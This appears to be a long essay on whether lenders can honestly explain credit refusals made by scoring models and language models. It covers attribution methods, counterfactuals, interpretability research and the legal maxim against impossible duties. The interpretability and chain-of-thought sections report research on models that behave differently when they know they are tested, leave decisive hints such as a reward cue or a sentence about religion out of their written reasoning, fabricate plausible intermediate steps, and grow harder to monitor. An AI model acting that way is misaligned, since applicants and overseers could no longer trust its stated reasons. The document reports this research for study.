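The question of what the principal reasons are therefore has more than one correct answer here, and the lender's choice of reference determines which one it gives. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the American statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason. The commentary on Regulation B gives both the comparison with applicants near the pass mark and a comparison with all applicants as examples.

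The same thing happens in more realistic models. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of her available revolving credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to her worse score. Her revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison was with narrow passers whose delinquency histories were more like hers and who used 27 percent of their credit on average.

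The law might be able to specify the comparison. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a reference close to the pass mark, because the letter should tell the applicant where she fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo method allows this, although its worked example uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

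A reference near the pass mark is a sensible choice, but different references there can give different attributions. In the two-input model, an applicant with debt 1 and three late payments scores exactly 3 and passes, as does one with debt 3 and one late payment. Compared with the first, debt accounts for our applicant's whole gap of 3. Compared with the second, late payments account for 5 and debt for minus 2, since our applicant owes less. Averaging the two approved files is worse, because the result, debt 2 and two late payments, scores 4 and would be refused. A regulator would have to specify the reference group and the method of averaging in some detail. The choice would be partly arbitrary, but it would at least stop each lender from making its own.

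Mixed files can also describe borrowers who could not exist. Utilization is the card balance divided by the credit limit, so if the lender switches only one of these three values, the model scores an impossible combination. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat all three as one block.

Dividing up joint effects can also hide the most useful reason. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilization add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint 4 points into 2 and 2, so a letter limited to two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilization would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the utilization figure were a data error, the letter would give the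 applicant no reason to check it.

### The smallest change that would have altered the decision

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the applicant's file that would have turned the refusal into an approval, and it does not need a reference applicant. The Court of Justice suggested something close to this in CK's case.

For our applicant, with her score of 6 and a limit of 3, there are three:

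- With debts of 10,000 dollars instead of 20,000, she would have scored 1 × 3 = 3.
- With one late payment instead of three, she would have scored 2 × 1 = 2.
- With debts of 15,000 dollars and two late payments, she would have scored 1.5 × 2 = 3.

All three counterfactuals are true, and none would work if she changed any less. Many can be true at once because there are many ways to get under a limit. With a few dozen inputs, there may be thousands.

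Choosing the smallest change doesn't settle which counterfactual to give either, because the sizes depend on the units. If the lender measures debt in tens of thousands of dollars, halving the debt is a change of 1 unit and the other change is 2, so halving the debt is smaller. If it measures debt in thousands, halving the debt is a change of 10 units and the other change is still 2, so the other change is smaller. Sovrano and colleagues note that counterfactual methods depend heavily on how they measure distance and on assumptions about which inputs can change independently. For example, an applicant who pays off a debt from her savings also reduces her savings.

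The most useful counterfactual depends on what the applicant wants to do with it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes counterfactuals from actionable recourse, which tells a person what she can do. Our applicant can pay down her debt but can't undo a late payment. But if the bank recorded one of her late payments by mistake, she needs an explanation that mentions them.

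The lender still has to choose which counterfactual to give, but this choice does less damage than the one it faces with attribution. Each counterfactual is a complete, testable claim. An applicant who acts on it will get under the limit if the rest of her file and the lender's model stay the same.

### When the methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, and 21 said they often saw the methods disagree. One described a loan denial where one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal.

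The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty inputs each. One method was a version of SHAP, and another was LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour close to the applicant and reports the weights. The other four used gradients, which measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each input. The methods disagreed about which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit than on a dataset of criminal defendants with seven inputs, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve such conflicts. In 86 percent of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not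 know how to resolve them.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. In the two-input model, one more unit of debt would add 3 to our applicant's score and one more late payment would add 2, so a gradient method puts debt first. The Shapley method with the reference (1, 0) puts late payments first. Both are right about what they measure, but the lender has to send one letter and still has to choose which result to put in it.

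Researchers have several tests of how faithful an explanation is, but Shanklin and colleagues show that three common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and checks whether the model still gives the same output. Another removes those inputs and checks whether the output changes. Suppose an applicant has both a bankruptcy and a court judgment, and the model applies a single penalty if either is present. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy does well on the first test, because the bankruptcy alone triggers the penalty, but badly on the second, because the judgment still triggers it when the bankruptcy is removed.

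Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete instruction, and that someone has to specify what it means based on the explanation's purpose. Lenders currently make that decision for lending.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a person who sees only the attributions can work out how the model would respond to a change. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. First, the shares add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average reference score. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share depends only on its own function.

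The theorem also assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that some reference values lie outside that range. The type of model must be flexible enough to fit almost any simple shape at inputs away from the applicant's, as ordinary neural networks are. Under these conditions, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling whether raising an input would raise or lower the score, or whether the input has any local effect.

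Suppose income alone determines the risk score, and our applicant scores 6 points worse than the reference applicant. The shares must add up to the gap, so income's share is 6 points however the score varies between their two incomes. Near her own income, the score may rise or fall as income increases. A letter saying that income was the principal reason would be true, but she could not infer from it that earning a little more would help.

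This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour the usual methods recover correctly, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. The lender can also skip attribution and query the model directly. In one example with ten inputs and a limit on how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90 percent of cases where a 5 percent change in an input moved the output by more than 1 percent, with no false alarms. Running version A that many times takes very little computing. Version A's trees also produce scores that move in steps,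 so they do not meet the theorem's exact assumptions, although the one-input example works just as well with steps.

More important for the law, the theorem is about predicting what would happen if the applicant's file changed. It doesn't show that Shapley values divide the gap incorrectly. So when a lender names income as a reason, that reason may be correct, but the lender would be wrong to tell the applicant that the letter is advice about what to change.

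*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different limit, which concerns retraining. When two inputs are strongly correlated and about equally useful, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. For example, training can produce one model that relies more on salary and another, equally accurate, that relies more on bonus. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, so a faithful ranking has to flip between them. The only other option is to call it a tie, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

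In one simulation, a lender had 10,000 applications, with five correlated forms of income and three unrelated inputs, and 25 models that differed only in their random starting point. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2 percent got a different top reason depending on which model the lender used. Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP a good stability rating, which is consistent with this result because the rating assumes a fixed model.

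The 43.2 percent figure comes from data with a lot of built-in overlap, so it is not an estimate for lenders in general. When Caraker and colleagues ran the same kind of check on 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, they found no unstable pairs. Some inputs were strongly correlated, but one of each pair was clearly more important. Of 77 public datasets, many unrelated to credit, 68 percent had at least one correlated pair whose order of importance flipped in more than a tenth of the trained models.

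An unstable reason can still be true. The letter only has to be accurate about the model that refused the applicant, so it isn't false just because another model would have produced a different reason. But the instability does make the reason less informative about her, since the reason partly reflects a random number the lender drew during training.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of 25 or more models and reporting ties where they occur. This creates a legal problem if only one model makes the decision, because the letter would give the average reasons of all the models instead of that model's reasons. The lender can avoid this by basing the decision on the models' average score. The Shapley shares of an average score are the average of the models' separate shares, so the letter would then be exact.

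### Justification in place of explanation

Górski argues that the law should move away from this whole line of work, and calls compliance through technical explanations alone a "regulatory fiction". In Górski's view, explanation methods serve developers, who use them to find bugs and improve models, but the same output gives consumers nothing they can use. Lawyers who were shown the output of such methods in a study were unsure what to make of it.

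The applicant should get a justification that sets out the facts of her case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument leading from them to the refusal. Nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity behind a ruling. But a court that relies on an expert can't just write that the expert decided, so a bank that relies on a score shouldn't be able to do the equivalent. Górski finds support in the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles borrowers to an explanation of the logic of automated processing and of its significance and effects on the decision. On Górski's reading, the directive displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring, and it applies even where automated processing is only "involved" in the assessment.

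The argument is right that applicants can make little use of a letter that is just a chart of Shapley values. Górski would still keep the technical methods, but only as raw material for a person to work from.

It is weaker on whether the justification has to be true of the decision. A judge's reasons partly constrain the judge, because an appeal court can test whether they support the result and parties in later cases can cite them, but a lender's letter does not constrain the scoring model that ran before it. In version A, the lender refused because the model's estimate fell below the cut-off, so the honest justification is that people with files like hers don't repay often enough. An argument about her debt ratio would justify a decision that the lender did not make. Górski suggests that language models could draft such justifications, with a layer of logical rules to support them. This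 would make the justifications cheaper to produce but no more likely to match the model.

A duty to justify decisions would be more useful if the lender's stated reasons bound it in other cases. If a lender tells an applicant that debt payments above 45 percent of income rule out a loan, a supervisor can search its records for borrowers above that limit. This check requires no interpretability, and it would have caught the opposite decisions on the same debt ratio in the religion experiment.

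### Small models and imperfect reasons

Most of these difficulties shrink when the model is small enough to read. Suppose the lender used a points table, with one point for every 10,000 dollars of debt and one for every late payment. The order of switching would no longer matter, and there would be no joint effects to divide. The choice of reference could still change the top reason. Compared with someone who has 10,000 dollars of debt and no late payments, the applicant has three more points for late payments and one more for debt. Compared with someone who has no debt and two late payments, she has two more points for debt and one more for late payments. But she could read the table and make any comparison herself, so the lender's choice would no longer determine what she learns.

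Even if a lender accepts any loss of accuracy to use a readable model, retraining can still change the weights of correlated inputs. Caraker and colleagues find this problem most extreme in Lasso, a type of linear model that tends to keep one of two near-duplicate inputs and drop the other.

For larger models, an imperfect reason is often still useful. Our applicant would get either "late payments" or "debt" as her principal reason, and improving either one enough would have got her the loan. Either reason also gives her something to check in her file. If the letter lists both, the choice of reference affects only their order. Some of the instability in the simulated lender's reasons is similarly harmless. The most common flip was between salary and bonus, and a letter that said "income" would have covered both.

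An imperfect reason harms the applicant when it leads her away from what she should check, as in the example with the wrong utilization figure. In version A, the lender can look for such cases before sending the letter by changing each input in turn to a passing applicant's value and rerunning the model to see whether the decision changes. Where two problems each trigger the same penalty, as with the bankruptcy and the court judgment, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the lender has to try pairs as well. Thirty inputs make 435 pairs, which a scoring model can score in well under a minute.

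## Explaining large language models from their internals and their written reasoning

The lender in version B can't switch thirty inputs one at a time, because its model read free text. It can instead look for an explanation in the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers the model computed while it read the file and wrote its answer, or in the page of reasoning the model wrote. Researchers have become much better at reading the internal activity since 2025, but they mostly get leads to test rather than reasons a lender could put in a letter. Anyone can read the written reasoning, but models are increasingly able to reach answers without it.

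### Tracing the steps inside the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one token at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Most of this computation happens in two types of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token with many small units called neurons.

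The obvious way to read a model is to label each neuron with what it responds to. Many researchers gave up on this because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a way around the problem. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Applied to the loan, the method would go like this:

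1. Find the features. Researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero for any given token. These units are called features, and many of them match a concept that a person can name. The network for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.
2. Label them. Researchers read passages of text that activate a feature and give it a short name, such as "debt" or "religious community".
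3. Substitute them. The features take the place of the MLP layers, and the researchers run the loan file through this replacement model. Wherever its numbers differ from the original's, they add a correction, so that it gives the same output on this file. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed.
4. Draw the arrows. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature, and finally to the token "refuse".
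5. Prune the graph. They drop the features and arrows that contribute little and group similar features by hand.
6. Test it. They go back to the original model, suppress a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is on this file and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much one unit of $s$ adds to $t$. If "debt" has an activity of 2 and each unit adds 0.5 to "unaffordable", the arrow has a weight of 1. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. So the method divides up every intermediate step in roughly the way that feature attribution divides up a final score.

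Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which is very good evidence that the Texas step helped cause the original answer. A lender that could show in the same way that features for an applicant's debt helped cause a refusal would have a faithful reason for it by almost any standard.

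It usually could not have done so in 2025. The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model was also a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for a small research model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts, after excluding the easy ones. The corrections in step 3 make the outputs match for a single file, but nobody can interpret the corrections, and the copy may still produce the same output through different mechanisms.

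Each graph explains only one token, and in version B a page of reasoning comes between the loan file and the word "refuse". The graph for that word would probably lead back to the model's own sentences about the debt ratio, and a researcher would then need more graphs to find out why the model wrote those sentences. With the default settings, pruning also removes about nine-tenths of the features and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained. That works well for a scientist, but it could remove one of the principal reasons for refusing the applicant.

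I worry more about how the graphs handle attention in cases of discrimination than in arithmetic, because they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

If the sentence about religion increased the model's attention to an overdraft, the graph could show the overdraft leading to the refusal but omit the sentence.

A tested graph can therefore support a positive statement, such as "the debts contributed to this refusal", but not a negative one, such as "religion played no part". Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that when a safety check using their method finds no problem, this is only modest evidence that none exists, because the method could easily have missed the part that mattered.

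The work is also slow. When the method succeeds, a trained person needs one or two hours to get the overall picture, and longer to validate it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about things like syntax.

### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026, presents a method whose output anyone can read. The method starts with two extra copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, on the theory that a description good enough to recover the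 activation must contain much of the information in it.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{average squared distance of activations from their mean}}$$

The pairs in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always predicting the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. A good part of what the activations contain is therefore lost in the reconstruction.

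This score doesn't reward descriptions for being true, but they turned out to be useful anyway. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began. This led the researchers to the explanation, which was a set of faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

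They also contain false statements at a substantial rate, and some quote sentences that are not in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. But they could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check directly. There is no similar way to check claims about the model's reasons.

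In version B, the description just before the recommendation might mention heavy debts and a minority faith. The lender should take this seriously and test it by removing the sentence about religion and running the file again, but it shouldn't copy the description into the refusal letter. If the description doesn't mention religion, the lender has learned little. In one safety test, the researchers' measure detected less awareness of being tested than the model had written down, apparently because they sampled only fifty tokens from a response of several thousand.

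Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which an automated auditor had to identify the secret motivation behind dozens of odd habits in a deliberately corrupted model, without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the new tool and under 3 percent without it. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still usually failed even though there was a hidden motivation to find. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads.

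### The return to single neurons

Several groups have questioned whether researchers need learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own neurons work as well as learned features for describing its computations with few parts. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. That work counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90 percent of these halves have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

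A neuron can be easier to interpret when researchers ask what it does as well as what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a Bible passage. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the passage is about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

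Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90 percent depends on what counts as "one thing". Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) have since tested the idea in more detail in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another open model. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When they switched off the weakest 92 percent of activations in the part of the model they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent.

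The main objection is that an explanation would involve too many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within that same 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear label, giving the lender a much better version of the printout that Sheh and Monteath described, the applicant still couldn't use it. The count somewhat overstates the difficulty, since most of those neurons probably have nothing to do with whether the application is approved.

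Neurons may be more useful for a narrow question. A lender running an open model could find the neurons that respond to religion, switch them off, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the lender has learned something important, but if it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so religion could have affected the decision through neurons that the lender left on.

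A lender that rents a closed model can't run this test. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, it is also uncertain how much of the neuron work carries over to closed models. Cammarata, however, reports similar results in open models with up to trillions of parameters.

### Narrower questions at the large laboratories

Two of the best-known interpretability teams no longer make a complete account of a model their first priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems. Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that learned features had been useful for generating hypotheses nobody had thought of, but that simpler tools did better when the team already knew which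 concept it was looking for.

One of these tools is a linear probe, a small classifier that detects a single concept in the activations. Another is subtraction, which Nanda describes Anthropic researchers using on a model that could behave differently when tested. They computed the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, it behaved as though nobody was testing it.

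Probes and subtraction are fairly well suited to checking for forbidden attributes, because the lender knows in advance which concepts to look for. A probe could show that the model had represented the applicant's religion, but not that religion affected the decision. Subtracting the activations associated with that religion tests its effect more directly. If a refusal then becomes an approval, religion probably mattered. This test could catch cases that deleting one sentence about religion would miss, such as when the bank statement also lists donations to a mosque. The subtraction might also disturb other things, so the lender would need to compare the result with that of subtracting something irrelevant.

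Anthropic's team has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. For example, when a model does something seriously wrong, the team investigates what in the situation drove its decision.

An explanation duty requires the reason for one particular output, and these investigations come closest to providing it. In them, specialists with full access to the model study a few notable incidents. But a lender has to write to every refused applicant, often within thirty days. So interpretability may help a court or regulator examine one disputed refusal well before it can help lenders write routine letters.

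Cammarata is more hopeful than either team about fully understanding models, and may be right. But since both teams have turned to other work, legislators would be unwise to assume that full understanding will come soon.

### Testing written reasoning with a planted hint

Written reasoning has none of these costs, and the lender gets it with every recommendation. To test whether it is faithful, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without a hint and pick out the cases where the answer changes to follow the hint. A faithful account of those answers would mention the hint, so the researchers count how often the reasoning does. They also need repeated runs, since a model's answer can change by chance.

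The religion experiment used a 2025 model and had much the same design, with the sentence about religion as the hint. The model seldom mentioned that sentence when the decision flipped.

Written reasoning can mislead even when every step looks relevant. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation on a problem where it already had a target answer. The model worked backwards from the target and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it, but its written steps would have looked like an ordinary calculation to a reader.

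In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a line of code in its instructions indicating that even numbers earn a reward. Without that line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and fed the difference back into the model, it gave odd numbers much more often. Here the internals revealed a cause that the model's text left out, though its behaviour on this prompt was sensitive to small changes, so the rates may not generalise.

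A hint test covers only the planted hint. If a model's written reasoning reliably mentions religion when the model has used it, the lender still doesn't know whether the reasoning would mention a postcode.

Written reasoning may also explain the loan decision especially poorly. A model may need to write out its steps to solve a hard math problem, in which case the text has to contain much of the work. But a strong model can probably judge a loan file without writing anything, so any reasoning it does write may leave out the factors that decided the outcome.

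Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that written reasoning was nevertheless a valuable way to watch for misbehaviour, though imperfect and possibly fragile. Being monitorable in this sense is different from reasoning faithfully. A safety monitor needs only some sign of a harmful plan in the text, so reasoning that is good enough for that purpose can still fail to give the applicant what she needs, which is the actual cause of her refusal.

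In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models of the time had little control over what their reasoning contained, which made it harder for them to hide things there.

OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) tracks two indirect measures of monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control that reasoning. Models that predict text better before any further training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase control, as can training on text that other models produced. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will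 be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

### Is the gap widening?

Methods for reading a model's internals have improved. In 2025, a specialist had to interpret a graph of features. By late 2026, software could describe activations in sentences, and AI agents could label neurons. It is less clear how much this helps explain a given decision, because the success rate of about a quarter was one team's rough estimate for one small model, and the newer studies measure other things, such as how well a description predicts a neuron's activity.

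Models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with a greater ability to reason without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

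Bakker and Anwar (2026), however, report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that they made several models easier to monitor by adding a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This may not help the applicant much. A paragraph that calls her debts insurmountable is highly informative about the output, because anyone who reads it can predict a refusal, but it can still leave out the sentence about religion.

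The gap is probably widening for anyone who relies on written reasoning alone. For those with access to the internals, it could be widening or narrowing, because nobody has a common measure of how fast the tools are improving and how fast the models are becoming too complex for them. The trend matters less for our lender than for a company running AI agents on difficult tasks, because judging a loan was already easy enough in 2025 that a model could leave a decisive factor out of its written reasoning.

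### The best evidence for each demand

For most of what the law requires, the lender's best evidence still comes from editing the applicant's file and running the model again. A language model usually chooses its tokens partly at random, so the lender has to run each version many times. Suppose the original file leads to a refusal in 90 runs out of 100, and removing the sentence about religion lowers that to 50. The sentence made refusal much more likely, but the lender can't tell whether it changed the outcome of the run that decided her application.

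A model's internals and written reasoning are useful mainly for choosing which edits to try. The table shows what a lender could offer in version B at the end of 2026.

| What the lender has to explain | Best available evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The data and procedure it used (GDPR) | Its own records, including its instructions to the model | Whether the model followed the instructions |
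| How different data would have changed the result (the Court of Justice's suggestion) | Repeated runs on edited files | The effect of edits that nobody tried |
| The principal reasons (Regulation B, Colorado's draft rules) | Candidates from the written reasoning and, with access, from activations; then repeated runs without each one | Factors that never became candidates, and a reliable ranking |
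| The main elements of the decision (AI Act Art. 86) | The loan officer's own grounds, if she really decided on them | If she just followed the model, the same as for principal reasons |
| How the system processed the applicant's information (California) | A causal graph, tested on the original model | Most of the mechanism, and any effect through attention patterns |
| Whether a forbidden attribute affected the decision | Paired files that differ only in that attribute; with access, probes, subtraction or switching off neurons | Proof that it had no effect on this applicant |

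## How courts and regulators treat duties that cannot be performed

Suppose an applicant in version B sues, and the lender admits that it cannot reliably rank the factors behind its refusal because no available method would let it. The lender could invoke the old legal maxim that the law does not compel the impossible. The Roman jurist Celsus wrote a version of it, and California's legislature put another into its Civil Code in 1872, as section 3531: "The law never requires impossibilities." Judges have given the maxim much less force than its wording suggests, and how much it helps the lender depends on why the lender cannot perform the duty.

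The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the best-known case for the maxim in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He tells of a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, one of which is to demand the impossible. Rex makes it a crime to sneeze or faint in his presence and gives subjects ten seconds to answer a summons. Legal rules are supposed to guide people's conduct, and a rule that nobody can follow cannot do that. Fuller concluded that a ruler who issued only such commands would not have made a legal system.

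Fuller also rejects the argument that legislators, like good teachers, may demand more than people can do in order to stretch them. He argues that a teacher can praise a pupil who falls short, but an official who finds that someone has broken an impossible rule must either punish her for something she could not help or ignore the breach, and people who see officials ignore breaches learn to take the law less seriously. Colorado's reported plan to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations" is a mild case of ignoring breaches.

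Fuller saw no sharp line between the impossible and the very difficult, and thought a rule that asks somewhat too much may be harsh without failing. He also did not object to making a company that blasts rock pay for any damage it causes, however careful it was. The law adds a cost to blasting and lets the company decide whether blasting is still worth it. It does not order the company never to cause damage, which would be impossible. Much of the argument about explanation duties is over whether using a language model to refuse loans is like blasting in this respect.

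### Five kinds of impossibility

A firm that calls a duty impossible may mean any of five things. The lender could plausibly say most of them.

- Impossible in principle. No method could ever do it. A statute that demanded the kind of ranking Caraker and colleagues' theorem rules out would be impossible in this sense. The current laws don't go that far.
- Impossible today. No available method works, but a later one might. A reliable ranking of everything that influenced version B's recommendation belongs here.
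- Too costly. If version B ran on an open model, the lender could hire specialists to trace the model's steps, one token at a time. On a loan of 5,000 dollars, this would probably cost more than the lender could hope to earn.
- Impossible for this duty-holder. Somebody else could do it, or at least do more of it. A lender that rents a closed model cannot examine its activations, but the developer can.
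- Impossible because of a choice the duty-holder made. The lender could have used a short points table and read the reasons straight off it.

These overlap for the lender in version B, which cannot rank the reasons with today's methods, cannot see inside the model it rents, and put itself in that position by renting it. The lender will argue that current science cannot provide the explanation, while the applicant's lawyer will point to the lender's decision to rent the model.

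### Pistols that mark their cartridges

One of the fullest judicial discussions of the maxim concerns a California handgun law. Microstamping means engraving tiny characters inside a pistol so that it marks each cartridge case it fires with its make, model and serial number, which police could use to trace a case left at a crime scene. In 2007, California's legislature classed new models of semiautomatic pistol as "unsafe" unless they marked the case in at least two places. Selling an unsafe handgun is punishable by up to a year in jail. The requirement was to start in 2010, provided the state's justice department certified that more than one manufacturer could use the technology free of patent restrictions. The department did so in May 2013.

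The National Shooting Sports Foundation, which represents the gun industry, sued, arguing that nobody could build such a pistol. It relied only on section 3531 and made no constitutional argument. The trial court threw the case out, but an appeal court revived it, holding that the foundation could present its evidence and that judges could invalidate the requirement if the evidence was good enough.

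In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018), the California Supreme Court assumed that compliance was impossible and still ruled for the state. Under the Civil Code, maxims like section 3531 help courts apply other provisions but do not qualify them, so impossibility can excuse a person from a statute only where the excuse fits what the legislature meant. Courts have excused missed filing deadlines when people could not have sued in time. In 1931, the California Supreme Court excused an irrigation district from drainage works that would have ruined it, reasoning that legislators never intended a district to "work its own destruction". In these cases, courts read an exception into a statute without striking it down. In the 2018 case, the court found nothing in the text or purpose of the handgun law that allowed such an exception once the department had issued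 its certificate.

Justice Chin agreed that the maxim cannot invalidate a statute but objected to the last step. The department had checked only for patents, as the state's lawyer conceded, so no official had ever decided whether the technology worked. Chin would have let a manufacturer argue later that compliance was impossible in its particular case. His view seems right, because the majority allowed no claims of impossibility after the certificate was issued, even though issuing it did not involve deciding whether compliance was possible.

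The decision binds only California's courts, but its reasoning would work against our lender elsewhere too. Under that reasoning, proving that nobody can explain a language model would not get an explanation duty struck down. The lender could ask for an exception, but it would have to show that legislators would have wanted one. Regulation B makes that hard, because its notices exist to tell applicants why they were refused, and an exception for opaque models would deny reasons to the applicants least able to guess them. Colorado's draft rules make it harder still, because they treat the inability to explain as a violation, so a lender that pleaded impossibility there would be admitting to one.

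Cost is a slightly better argument, since the irrigation district won on it, but the district faced ruin. In 1990, a California appeal court rejected a county's argument that it was too poor to pay its share of a welfare programme, because the county had not proved that it could not pay. A lender whose explanations would be expensive but not ruinous is in a position closer to the county's than to the district's.

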